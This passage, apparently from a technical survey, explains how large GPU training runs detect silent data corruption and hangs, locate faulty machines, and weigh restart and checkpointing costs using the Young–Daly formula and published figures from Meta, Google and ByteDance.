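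Finding the machine can take longer. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, tracing the 37 numerical interruptions to seven hosts took several hours to several days per investigation. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion, all in one expert in one layer, suddenly jumped by more than 10⁷. Salpekar and colleagues found the host by identifying which server had stored that part of the model.

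Rare errors take especially large amounts of computing to trace because engineers have to repeat the work until the error returns. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly changes the loss in 1% of attempts, finding it with ordinary software tests uses 2.9% as much computing as the full training run. At 0.1% of attempts, the search uses 29% as much, and at 0.01%, nearly three times as much as the full run.

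The latest checkpoint may also be corrupt. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, notes that a checkpoint can be complete and readable but contain wrong weights. Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, an error occurs at step 1,050, and engineers notice it at step 1,400. They have to return to step 1,000 and lose 400 steps, whereas a crash would lose them at most 100. If they do not know when the error occurred, they may go back even further.

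Rolling back is not always worthwhile. In the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, each error lasted one to five steps and set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. If large models recovered this well, discarding 400 steps would lose more progress than the error did. But engineers rarely know how much damage an error has done, and a defective GPU that stays in the job will probably cause more damage.

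### Repeating the calculation

In deterministic replay, engineers repeat a training step with the same data and check that the results match bit for bit. This only works if healthy hardware always gives identical results, which normal training does not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 gives 1 in that order, but 0 if the last two are added first. Engineers therefore have to keep the order of additions in every calculation and collective operation, as well as all random choices, the same in both runs.

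At ByteDance, these restrictions changed the step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Meta runs its deterministic test on single hosts, with some attention optimisations and automatic tuning switched off.

Google used deterministic replay for its first Gemini models, along with tests on idle machines and hot spares, according to *Gemini* (2023). Finding a machine that was corrupting data could still take many hours in earlier large runs. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums (short codes calculated from the data) from each chip. It usually found defective chips within a few minutes. The software repeated about 0.25% of the run's steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error.

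Replay can miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time, unless another chip repeats the calculation. It can also miss very rare errors. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in only one of every 100 million replays.

### Comparing replicas

Replicas normally train on different data, so their gradients differ even when all the hardware is healthy. To make them comparable, ByteDance's SDCHunter divides the replicas into two halves after an alert and gives both the same data. It then compares checksums of the data that passes between pipeline stages. If the halves disagree, a third copy on healthy machines can show which half is wrong.

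This takes fewer than 100 steps, with an overhead below 4%. The job can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, while engineers separately identify the faulty GPU. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs, but it starts only after someone or something has noticed a problem.

SCOUT is designed to look for errors continuously. Between training steps, GPUs with the same role in different replicas run one layer on the same input, and the software reports any GPU that disagrees with the majority. At least three GPUs are necessary, because two can disagree without showing which is wrong. If a model has *N* layers and the software tests *V* versions of the input every *I* steps, then approximately

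extra computing = *V* ÷ (*I* × *N*)

With three versions, 20 steps and 50 layers, this is an estimated 0.3%. A rare error can easily occur between tests and be missed, so a checkpoint counts as safe only after enough tests without errors.

Ma and colleagues suggest adding one replica that repeats another replica's work in each step, switching to a different one every time. With 128 replicas, this would require 0.8% more GPUs and check each replica once every 128 steps.

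### Checksums and warning signs

Checksums can also test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. The software adds a row containing the column totals to the first matrix. After the multiplication, the last row of the result should equal the column totals of the rows above it. The method does not extend easily to non-linear operations, and Ma and colleagues found that it did not reliably detect the errors on their defective servers.

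Comparing checksums from two runs works for any operation, but frequent checks are slow. Zheng and colleagues measured an overhead of 4.3% when checking only where GPUs communicate, 37% when checking after every layer and 684% when checking after every kernel. The fastest option can identify the faulty GPU but not the faulty operation. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance tool, which calculates checksums around a model's main operations and has detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption.

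Monitoring for unusual values takes less time. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in the size of weight updates and repeated the step when they found one. This added about 1% to the running time, compared with 1.65 to 6.76% for Xia and colleagues' protection. The loss returned to normal in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, but the software inserted no errors during the repeated steps, when a real defect might cause another error.

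### Why nobody knows the true rate

Published figures count different things:

| Training run | What the company counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Corruption events expected to affect training | One every week or two |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 6 in 54 days |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Repeated steps that confirmed a hardware error | About 1 in 6,700 of all steps |
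| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from NaNs or silent corruption | 37, or roughly one every two days |

The last figure is an estimate based on Meta's average interruption rate. It also depends on how quickly Meta removed bad machines, because the seven hosts caused an average of five interruptions each. The number of defective hosts would better measure hardware quality, while the number of interruptions would better measure lost time.

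All these counts leave out errors that nobody noticed. Ma and colleagues found that a machine can corrupt calculations throughout a run without changing the loss curve. Better detection can therefore raise the reported error rate even if the hardware is no worse.

Measuring the errors can also change how often they occur. One of Ma and colleagues' servers rarely made errors when the software checked every part of each layer, but made them in every step when it checked less often. The extra checks reduced the load on the chips. Zheng and colleagues also saw lower error rates on two GPUs after adding detailed monitoring.

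Even the success rates of detection tools depend on which defects people have already found. In ByteDance's comparison, standard stress tests caught 20 to 37.5% of the confirmed defective GPUs, while SDCHunter caught all of them. In a test with artificial errors, whose full number the researchers knew, SDCHunter caught 91%.

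## Hangs and the search for the faulty machine

Unlike silent corruption, which leaves a job running, a hang stops it without a crash. Often no machine reports an error for many minutes. Engineers have to notice that training has stopped and then find the cause among thousands of machines that are all waiting.

### How one missing rank blocks the rest

In PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, the CPU schedules calculations and collective operations in advance, and the GPU runs them in order. NCCL does not check that every rank has scheduled the same operations. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains that if one rank skips an all-reduce or starts a different operation, the other GPUs in the group wait for it indefinitely.

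The wait spreads because each GPU belongs to several groups. Suppose that GPUs 1 and 2 share a tensor-parallel group, GPUs 2 and 3 share a data-parallel group, and GPU 1 gets stuck loading data:

1. GPU 2 joins the tensor-parallel all-reduce and waits for GPU 1.
2. GPU 3 finishes its own work, joins the gradient all-reduce and waits for GPU 2.
3. The GPUs in GPU 3's other groups wait for GPU 3, and so on.

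Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mycroft*, found that a stall can spread through a whole cluster in a few hundred milliseconds.

PyTorch ends such waits with a watchdog, a CPU thread that stops the process with an error if a collective takes longer than a set limit, ten minutes by default. In the example, the error appears on GPU 2 or 3, which are healthy, because GPU 1 never joined the all-reduce, so its watchdog has nothing to time. PyTorch also offers a second monitor that ends the process if the watchdog itself gets stuck.

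Kim and colleagues found that the three-hour hang at Samsung SDS began when rank 3 entered the all-reduce that came before saving a checkpoint, while other ranks were still training and had started a different operation. The ranks had different amounts of data, so the engineers solved the problem by giving them all the same number of steps.

### Software bugs and broken machines

Software probably causes most hangs across a company's whole fleet. At Meta, more than 60% of watchdog timeouts came from problems on the CPU side, such as a stuck data loader or ranks that followed different paths through the code. Network and hardware problems caused 20 to 30%. *CCL-D* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware faults caused a similar share, 29%, of hangs over a year in production clusters. In 59% of those hangs, GPUs had started mismatched operations, and in 12%, some ranks had never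 joined the operation.

The causes of hangs may be different in the largest jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* lists 26 hangs in one month among jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, tracing 21 to infrastructure and five to users' code. The sample is small, and "infrastructure" includes system software and remote storage as well as hardware. Meta's figures, however, come from four training systems, three of which train recommendation models.

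The cause of a hang matters because replacing a machine cannot fix a software bug. The Samsung job would probably have hung again at the same point on new hardware.

### Choosing a timeout

A ten-minute wait on 100,000 GPUs wastes

100,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 GPU-hours

which is as much time as one GPU provides in 1.9 years. With a 30-minute limit, each hang would waste 50,000 GPU-hours before anyone began to look for the cause.

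A short timeout can stop a healthy job. In Meta's largest runs, a normal step takes about 20 seconds, but the first step after a restart can take several minutes because the software has to compile code and prepare data. A two-minute limit would be enough for ordinary steps but might end the job during the first step after every restart.

The best timeout depends on how often it causes false alarms. Cutting the timeout from ten minutes to two saves eight minutes per real hang. If an unnecessary restart takes ten minutes, the shorter timeout saves time overall only if it causes fewer than four false alarms for every five real hangs. Repeating lost steps adds to the time each false alarm wastes.

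Raising the time limit rarely fixes a timeout. PyTorch reports that almost all the timeouts at Meta came from ranks that had fallen out of sync, so a longer limit would only have prolonged the wait. A longer limit helps when a rank is just slow, for example because its code takes longer to compile.

Engineers can avoid much of the wait by checking the hardware directly. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, detects these faults well before a timeout of about ten minutes would:

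| Fault | Time to detect with direct checks |
|---|---|
| Operating system kernel fault | 2 seconds |
| Lost GPU or stuck driver | 10 seconds |
| Crashed network card | 30 seconds |
| Failed switch | 60 seconds |

The switch check takes longer because ByteRobust waits for two failed responses in a row. These checks cannot detect a hang in which every component appears healthy.

### Why the search takes so long

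Detecting a hang does not reveal where it started. On a cluster of 1,000 H800 GPUs, Gu and colleagues recorded 91 interruptions in three months. Hangs and slowdowns made up 35% of them but took 70 hours to diagnose, 59% of the total diagnosis time. They averaged about 2.2 hours per case, compared with 50 minutes for other interruptions.

*Flare* (2025) reports that a common way to find the faulty machine is to stop the job and run communication tests on all its GPUs. However, stopping the job removes the conditions that caused the hang. In one case at ByteDance, a defective GPU stopped every rank at almost the same moment. Short tests after the timeout found nothing, and the fault returned only after engineers had trained a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

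With PyTorch's Flight Recorder, each rank keeps a list of its recent collectives during the original job. The list records each collective's type, size and position in the sequence, and whether it was scheduled, started or completed. When a timeout occurs, a signal sent over a separate network channel makes every rank, including any that are stuck, save its list. Engineers then compare the lists to look for a rank that is missing or doing something different.

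### Meta's wait-for graphs

Meta also analyses jobs while they are running. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job has stopped, the tool traces the hang in two stages:

1. It builds a wait-for graph of collectives, in which an arrow from one collective to another means that the first cannot finish until the second does. A collective with no outgoing arrow, called a leaf, is where the job is blocked.
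2. It builds a second graph of the ranks in that collective. The records show which ranks never joined and which joined but made no progress. The leaves of this graph are the ranks that all the others are waiting for.

In the earlier example, the gradient all-reduce waits for the tensor-parallel all-reduce, which is the leaf. In the tensor-parallel all-reduce, GPU 2 waits for GPU 1, so GPU 1 is the suspect. GPU 3 may report an error, but the first graph rules out GPU 3's collective as the origin of the hang.

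If two ranks wait for each other in different collectives, the arrows form a loop with no leaf, which suggests a programming error more than a faulty machine.

For a job that is slow but still running, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in collectives. The slowest GPU has the shortest total because the others wait for it. For example, if two GPUs join a collective 0.5 seconds before a third, and the transfer then takes 0.1 seconds, the first two record 0.6 seconds and the third records 0.1. A GPU with more work than the others would also join last, so a short total does not prove a hardware fault.

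The analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs or more. The records usually take up less than one megabyte of the server's ordinary memory per GPU, and collecting them does not slow training.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 2.2%, it narrowed the search to a small group that included the faulty server. This usually happened when the records did not show whether the sender or the receiver had failed.

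The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, and the engineers chose which faults to cause. Real faults on 100,000 GPUs may be harder to trace. All the test faults caused hangs, so the 97.8% figure does not apply to the method for slow jobs.

### Looking inside the exchange

To help tell a faulty sender from a faulty receiver, ByteDance's tool Mycroft divides each transfer into its separate network flows. For each flow, it counts how many chunks of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have arrived. It records these counts about every 100 milliseconds, so they remain available if the transfer stalls.

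| State of the stalled transfer | Possible cause at this end | Possible cause at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | The transfer was not set up | Another rank is blocking it |
| More prepared than sent | Network fault | Receiver not ready |
| More sent than delivered | Network fault | Receiver failed |
| All three counts equal and above zero | GPU has stopped supplying data | – |

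Comparing both ends can often identify the faulty machine. If the sender has sent data that never arrived, and the receiver's own three counts are equal, the receiver is probably at fault.

Stalls spread so quickly that Mycroft can detect one by monitoring at most ten ranks per job. It then retrieves the records of the affected groups. In a test on 32 GPUs, Mycroft lengthened a training step from 1,116 to 1,119 milliseconds. Mycroft traces only communication, so ByteDance combines it with Flight Recorder and a program that shows which line of code each process has reached. In one hang, these records showed that a single rank was stuck loading data while its tensor-parallel partners waited.

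CCL-D similarly counts the send and receive instructions each GPU has carried out and flags as suspect any rank whose count differs from the others. It also measures how fast data moves to help find slow ranks.

### Comparing machines with their peers

ByteDance's Minder looks for faulty machines without needing access to the communication library (Deng, Shi and colleagues, *Minder*, 2024). Machines in a training job normally do similar work, so their processor use, memory use and network traffic should rise and fall together. Minder takes readings every second, removes random noise with a small neural network for each type of reading, and calculates how much each machine's readings differ from the others'. It raises an alert if the same machine stands out for about four minutes.

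This works poorly when many machines fail together. At ByteDance, a rebooting switch can take 32 machines offline, and the effects spread to other machines too quickly for once-a-second readings to capture. Such cases made up less than 1% of faults.

Wang's SCOUT uses the same majority vote for hangs as for silent corruption. A separate CPU process compares the sequence of collectives on matching ranks, and it can keep doing so when the training processes are stuck.

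NVIDIA (2026) presents Attribution, an open-source tool that works mainly from the records a job leaves. It gathers the job's logs, hardware readings and scheduler history, then applies fixed rules about the order of events to separate the original fault from the errors that followed. In NVIDIA's example, a poor NVLink signal on one node causes NCCL errors on other ranks. The company uses Attribution on millions of jobs a week, but that usage doesn't measure how often the diagnoses are right.

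### How well the tools work

| Tool | Evidence | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tool | About 1,500 deliberate faults | Right server in 97.8% of cases | Under 5 seconds per analysis |
| Minder | Real faults, from a set of 150 | Right machine in 88.3% of cases | 3.6 seconds, after four minutes of unusual readings |
| Mycroft | 1,253 analyses in two months | One suspect network flow in 705 cases (56%) | 60% within 20 seconds, all within a minute |
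| CCL-D | One year on a 4,000-GPU cluster | Nearly all known types of hang and slowdown covered | Within 6 minutes |

These results do not show which tool is best. Minder was tested on real faults, but only those where engineers could later confirm the faulty machine, which may leave out the hardest cases. It also raised false alarms when nothing was wrong, giving it a precision of 90.4%. Mycroft narrowed the search to one flow 56% of the time, but its accuracy is unknown because ByteDance could not establish the true cause of every interruption.

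The reported times also cover different steps. Minder's 3.6 seconds is only the time to retrieve and process the data. Minder runs at intervals, for example every eight minutes, so an alert can arrive as late as 12 minutes after the first unusual reading. Mycroft detects 90% of stalls within 15 seconds and then begins its analysis. That makes it much more useful than Minder for a complete hang, but Minder can find a deteriorating machine before the job stops. Manual diagnosis at ByteDance took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days, so even the slower tools can save a lot of time.

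### Removing the whole group

ByteRobust does not always try to find the exact machine. When a job hangs, it follows these steps:

1. It records the stack trace of every training process, which is the chain of functions the process is currently running.
2. It groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy.
3. It finds a parallel group that the remaining machines share, such as one pipeline.
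4. It removes every machine in that group and restarts the job with replacements.

In an example with 16 machines, the last machine gets stuck in an all-gather. Three others in its pipeline stop while sending or receiving data, and the remaining 12 wait for the gradient exchange. ByteRobust removes all four machines in that pipeline without determining which one caused the hang.

For slow jobs, it compares the traces five times, ten seconds apart, and removes the group that stands out most often.

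ByteRobust removes all the machines in a pipeline together. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline covers eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty, so ByteRobust also removes six or seven healthy ones. During one hang, it removed six machines and restarted the job. Several days of background tests then found defective GPUs in two of them.

This method resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns in two production runs on 9,600 GPUs each. Effective training time reached 97% in the longer run, which lasted three months. Fast restarts, frequent checkpoints and quick software updates also contributed to that figure, so we can't use it to work out how much time group removal saved.

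ByteRobust uses simpler responses for most failures. In 19 large jobs, removing machines that had failed a direct check solved 33% of failures, restarting without changes solved 23%, and returning to an earlier version of the code solved 9%. Only 1.2% needed the most elaborate test, which repeats training on small groups of machines and then regroups them. With 24 machines, engineers might first test six groups of four, then six different groups. If machine 13 is faulty, one group fails each time, and machine 13 is the only machine in both failing groups. The test works only if the fault returns and affects a single machine.

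ByteRobust removes machines quickly, but this does not help it detect a hang sooner. One of its triggers is ten minutes without network traffic, the same length as PyTorch's default timeout.

### When exact diagnosis is worth the wait

Keeping the job stopped for an exact diagnosis spares healthy machines from removal, but all the other GPUs have to wait. The two costs are equal when

extra diagnosis time = healthy GPUs removed × time they are away ÷ GPUs in the job

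If ByteRobust removes seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each and testing them takes a day, this wastes as much GPU time as 8.4 minutes of extra waiting in a job on 9,600 GPUs, or 48 seconds in a job on 100,000 GPUs. Removing the group wastes less GPU time if identifying the exact faulty machine would prolong the wait by more than that.

Diagnosis can take longer when hardware is removed in larger units. If a pipeline covered eight racks of 72 GPUs and only one rack was faulty, removing all eight for a day would waste as much GPU time on the seven healthy racks as a 100,000-GPU job would waste by waiting 7.3 minutes.

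The formula assumes that replacements are ready. An exact diagnosis matters more when spares are scarce. For a simulated job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, ByteDance planned four hot spares because it expected machines to fail independently. One pipeline in that job covers eight machines, so replacing all eight would use up the spares and require finding and preparing four more machines.

Fast tools such as Meta's and Mycroft make the choice easier because they can often identify a suspect machine in less than a minute. Engineers can wait for that result and remove the whole group only if the faulty machine is still unclear. If the job hangs again at the same point on new machines, the cause is probably software, and removing more hardware would waste time.

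Engineers still need to find the exact cause, because otherwise a faulty machine may return to service or a bug may stop the next run. They can usually do this after the job has restarted, by checking the saved records and testing the removed machines separately.

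## What a restart costs

After a faulty machine is removed, every GPU still has to start its software, reconnect to the others and load the last checkpoint. The job then has to repeat the training steps it had completed since that checkpoint. On 100,000 GPUs, the restart alone can take ten minutes.

### From the fault to regained progress

Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, distinguish two kinds of state that a failed process takes with it. Model state consists of the weights and the optimizer's data, which a checkpoint preserves. Process state consists of everything the running program has set up, such as memory buffers and connections to other GPUs, and a new process has to build it again. Recovery therefore has seven stages:

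1. Detection: the software notices that a rank has crashed or stopped responding, and engineers or diagnostic tools locate the fault.
2. Replacement: the scheduler finds a healthy machine.
3. Process start: each machine starts the training program and checks its hardware.
4. Reconnection: the ranks set up their NCCL connections.
5. Loading: each GPU loads its part of the last checkpoint.
6. First step: the software compiles code, sets up checkpointing and loads several batches of data in advance.
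7. Repeated work: the job trains again on the steps since the checkpoint.

Salpekar and colleagues measured how the stages from replacement to the first step change with job size. They could not repeat the tests because each one used so many GPUs, so some of the differences may be noise.

| Stage | Time at Meta | Effect of adding GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement without hot spares | Up to 5 minutes | Varies widely |
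| NCCL start-up | 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds on 98,000 | Grows quickly |
| Process start and loading | No separate figure | Grows little |
| First step | Several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step | Varies, especially without hot spares |
| Whole restart | Up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs | Grows |

Without hot spares, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests a complete set again. Hot spares shorten this stage considerably because the job keeps its healthy machines and replaces only the failed ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* similarly reports that, in simulated failures, the time to reschedule a whole job rose markedly with its size, while the time to bring in hot spares stayed constant.

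Less serious faults may not require a full restart. In a cluster of thousands of GPUs, *MoFa* reports an average recovery time of 141 seconds when only the crashed processes had to restart, 262 seconds when the scheduler also had to move part of the job, and 307 seconds when it had to reschedule everything. These cases occurred in a ratio of about 3:6:1, so the average across all three was 230 seconds.

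A small cluster can take longer to restart than a large one. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that a 504-GPU cluster took an average of 33 minutes to load checkpoints and training data over 20 restarts. That is more than three times as long as Meta's entire restart on about 200 times as many GPUs. The storage system delivered only 21.5% of its maximum read speed during these restarts, so a faster network would probably not have helped much.

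### Why reconnecting slows down

NCCL's start-up time grew almost twelvefold when the number of GPUs grew sixfold, from 16,000 to 98,000. Si and colleagues attribute this to tasks that the ranks perform one after another and to calculations that grow with the square of the number of ranks.

In standard NCCL, every rank contacts a central server to find the others. On 100,000 GPUs, the last rank waits 100 seconds to connect. Beyond 64,000 ranks, the requests overflow a queue, and some connections reset without an error message. NCCL must also map the connections between GPUs, which took 10 seconds on 48,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues expect this to take around 100 seconds on 100,000 GPUs, although scaling the 10 seconds with the square of the number of GPUs would give only 43.

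Standard NCCL needed more than four minutes to start on 96,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers replaced the central server with a faster shared directory, reduced the exchanges from seven to four and rewrote the slowest calculations. These changes made creating the main communication group up to 11 times as fast, which would cut four minutes to about 22 seconds. The 200 seconds in the table also come from a customised NCCL, but they cover all of a job's connections. A job has around ten communication groups, which may explain much of the difference.

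ByteDance had the same problem on far fewer GPUs. Jiang and colleagues measured a start-up time of 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, partly because all the processes waited for each other after setting up each group. Shortening these waits cut the time to 361 seconds, and removing most of them cut it to less than 5. More than 10,000 GPUs then started in under 30 seconds. Much of the original delay therefore came from inefficient software and was avoidable.

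### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a job has to repeat, but each one can interrupt training. Suppose that a job stops for a time *C* to save a checkpoint and trains for an interval *τ* between checkpoints. Its MTBI is *M*, and each restart takes *R*. The job loses time in three ways:

- Saving takes *C* in every interval *τ*.
- An interruption is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so the job repeats *τ*/2 on average, once every *M*.
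- Restarting takes *R*, also once every *M*.

As long as these losses are small,

lost share ≈ *C*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−*C*/*τ*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *τ* = √(2*CM*)

At this interval, saving and repeated work cost the same amount, and the total loss is √(2*C*/*M*) + *R*/*M*.

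In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young derived the square-root rule for the mainframes of the time. For an IBM computer that failed every 14.72 hours and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints was 21 minutes. In *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006), Daly extended the rule to systems that fail more often. Engineers now usually call it the Young–Daly formula.

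A modern example has two jobs, both with a stall of 2.4 seconds, which Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024) estimates for Llama 3. The smaller job has an MTBI of 3 hours, close to Llama 3's, and the larger has one of 18 minutes, which Meta expects on 100,000 GPUs. The assumed restart times are 5 minutes for the smaller job and 10 minutes for the larger.

| | *M* = 3 hours, *R* = 5 minutes | *M* = 18 minutes, *R* = 10 minutes |
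|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 3.8 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Saving | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Repeated work | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Restarting | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Total lost | 4.9% | 62.2% |

In the larger job, a checkpoint every 72 seconds means one every three or four steps. Even so, almost all the lost time comes from restarting.

Slow checkpoints can reverse this balance. Kokolis and colleagues assume that a restart and a checkpoint stall each take five minutes on Meta's research clusters. By their formula, a job on 12,288 GPUs of the less reliable cluster would have an effective training time of about 74%. Cutting the checkpoint stall to ten seconds would raise it to 92%.

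Choosing the wrong checkpoint interval can also waste time. *PHOENIX* (2026) presents a system that replaces a failed node without restarting the whole job. Its evaluation compares this with ordinary restarts in a 64-node job that would run for 2.41 days and save a checkpoint every 2.9 hours. One simulated failure came 18 steps after a checkpoint and another 2,366 steps after. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds in both cases, but repeating the lost steps would take 37 seconds after the first failure and 82 minutes after the second. PHOENIX took about 30 seconds each time.

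The comparison makes ordinary restarts look worse than they need to be, because this job saved checkpoints infrequently. Each checkpoint took 8.9 seconds, and the job failed twice in 2.41 days. With those figures, the square-root rule gives a checkpoint interval of 23 minutes, which would reduce the average repeated work after a failure from 87 minutes to 11.

The rule also assumes that engineers notice a failure at once. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that if errors take very long to detect, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection delay. Silent corruption can cause such delays.

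### Where the approximation breaks down

The simple formula works only if the stall, the restart and the checkpoint interval are all short compared with the mean time between interruptions (MTBI). *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives the same condition for Young's and Daly's first-order formulas. A 10-minute restart with an 18-minute MTBI violates this condition. If restarts took longer than the MTBI, the formula would give a loss above 100%.

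Daly therefore allowed for failures during restarts and for several failures between two checkpoints. If failures strike at random, the result is

total time ÷ useful time = (*M*/*τ*) × *e*^(*R*/*M*) × (*e*^((*τ* + *C*)/*M*) − 1)

For the example with an MTBI of 3 hours, this gives a loss of 4.8%, almost the same as the simple formula's 4.9%. With an MTBI of 18 minutes, the loss is 46% instead of 62%. The results differ because the simple formula adds ten minutes for every failure, while a failure during a restart adds less. If a second failure comes four minutes into a restart, the job loses 14 minutes in total, not 20.

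Daly also tested a job with a 5-minute save, a 10-minute restart and an average of 15 minutes between interrupts. The first-order model failed entirely in this case, but the full model closely matched a simulation. Such a job would do useful work only about a fifth of the time.

Published formulas differ in how the restart time affects the best checkpoint interval. Saxena and colleagues add it to the MTBI, *MoFa* subtracts it, and in Daly's full model it has no effect. For the 18-minute example, these methods give intervals of 92, 46 and 70 seconds, respectively. The choice hardly matters, because Daly's formula gives an effective training time of 53 to 54% for all three.

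### Meta's 44% estimate

Salpekar and colleagues use a simpler calculation for 100,000 GPUs. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and the restart takes 10, the job trains for the remaining 8:

effective training time = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

This assumes that failures come at regular intervals. If they come at random, the job can train whenever the last failure was more than ten minutes ago, which is true *e*^(−10/18) = 57% of the time.

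Neither percentage includes repeated work. With failures at regular intervals and a checkpoint every 72 seconds, saving and repeating steps would lower the 44% to about 40%. Less frequent checkpoints would lower it much further. The fault-tolerant system that Meta built for this scale saves to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, because a recovering GPU normally gets its data from a healthy replica. At that interval, a job that restarted from storage every 18 minutes would never reach its next checkpoint and would make no progress. If the failures were random, it would sometimes reach a checkpoint, and its effective training time would be about 20%.

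The failure rate is also uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18 minutes between failures as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. At the failure rate of Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, training would stop about every 50 minutes. A 10-minute restart would then leave 80% of the time for training, before subtracting the time spent repeating lost work.

### Faster ways to save and load

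The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to stop computing on all the GPUs until the checkpoint has reached permanent storage. Their power draw falls while they wait. Newer methods shorten different parts of this process.

| Method | Stall while saving | Repeated work | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | Much shorter | Less, because the job can save more often | Unchanged |
| In-memory | Much shorter | Less, because the job can save more often | Usually faster |
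| Peer-to-peer | None for the live copy | Little or none | Faster |

In asynchronous checkpointing, the GPUs copy their data to the server's main memory, then continue training while the CPU writes the data to storage. *C* in the formula is then only the time the GPUs are stopped, even if the file takes minutes to reach storage.

In ByteDance's tests with a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, each simple copy of a checkpoint to ordinary memory stopped training for 1.84 seconds and lowered MFU to 70% of its usual value. ByteRobust's method cut the stall to 0.04 seconds and kept 99% of the usual MFU. With a larger model on 8,192 GPUs, it cut the stall from 0.22 to 0.01 seconds.

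A job can save only so often before it slows down. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) reports that an asynchronous system called CheckFreq saves every 14 to 19 steps and another, PCcheck, every 10. If a job saves every step or every few steps, the copying may not fully overlap with computation. *Checkmate* (2025) presents a system that saves after every step, using copies of the gradients that the GPUs already send over the network. After a failure, the job then repeats half a step on average, compared with three steps if it saves every six.

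In-memory checkpointing keeps copies of the training state in the memory of other nodes, so the job does not depend on slow remote storage. One such system, Gemini (unrelated to Google's models), can save checkpoints up to eight times as often as CheckFreq. *Leto* reports that recovery on 64 A100 GPUs still took 88 seconds with in-memory copies and partly prepared spare processes. Set-up and loading took 35 seconds, and repeating work took the other 53.

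Memory loses its contents when a node loses power. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes REFT, which spreads extra data across nodes so that the others can reconstruct what a failed node held. A job still needs checkpoints in permanent storage in case many nodes fail together. Some systems also need storage for ordinary recoveries. In the tests reported in *TierCheck* (2026), Gemini wrote its copies to the shared file system after a failure and loaded them from there, which took 15.4 seconds. Repeating the lost steps took another 17.9 seconds.

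Peer-to-peer recovery relies on replicas holding the same weights. In Meta's system, a healthy GPU copies its current state to its server's memory, and the replacement GPU fetches it from there. The transfer avoids the network that the GPUs use for training and usually takes less time than one 20-second training step. The replacement receives the state from the latest step, so the job does not have to return to an old checkpoint. Just-in-time checkpointing relies on the same redundancy but saves a checkpoint only after the software detects a failure.

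These methods work only if another GPU holds the same data. If a job shards its optimizer state across all the replicas, no replica has a complete copy, so the job has to store additional copies.

### Do hardware failures limit scaling?

Epoch AI argues that they do not. Its argument has five steps:

1. Llama 3's checkpoint contained about 4,860 gigabytes. At 2 terabytes per second, saving it took 2.43 seconds. With one failure every 50,000 GPU-hours, the best interval on 16,384 GPUs is about four minutes, and saving and repeated work cost 2.1% of the time.
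2. If the model stayed the same and only the number of GPUs grew, the time between failures would shrink to the saving time at about 70 million GPUs.
3. Copying each GPU's data to four other GPUs would take only 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million.
4. A larger cluster would train a larger model, but it would also have more network capacity. Taking both into account, the limit is at least 94 billion GPUs.
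5. A cluster of one million GPUs would lose about 20 nodes an hour. If replacing them took a day, it would need 480 spares, less than 0.4% of its nodes.

Epoch AI argues convincingly that saving checkpoints will not limit the size of training runs. Its argument assumes stalls of 0.32 seconds, and later work supports it, with ByteDance's stalls lasting only a few hundredths of a second.

The calculation leaves out *R*/*M*, the time spent restarting. Epoch AI separately estimates that Llama 3 needed about five minutes to recover, but does not include this in the loss. At the same failure rate, the average time between failures would equal a five-minute restart at 600,000 GPUs and a ten-minute restart at 300,000. A job could still make progress at these sizes because random failures sometimes leave longer gaps, but it would train only 37% of the time, even with instant checkpoints and no repeated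 work.

Epoch AI's proposals would shorten parts of the restart: spare nodes speed up replacement, and copies in GPU memory speed up loading. The GPUs would still have to reconnect and run a slow first step. In Meta's tests on 98,000 GPUs, each of these two stages took about 200 seconds, so together they account for about two thirds of a ten-minute restart.

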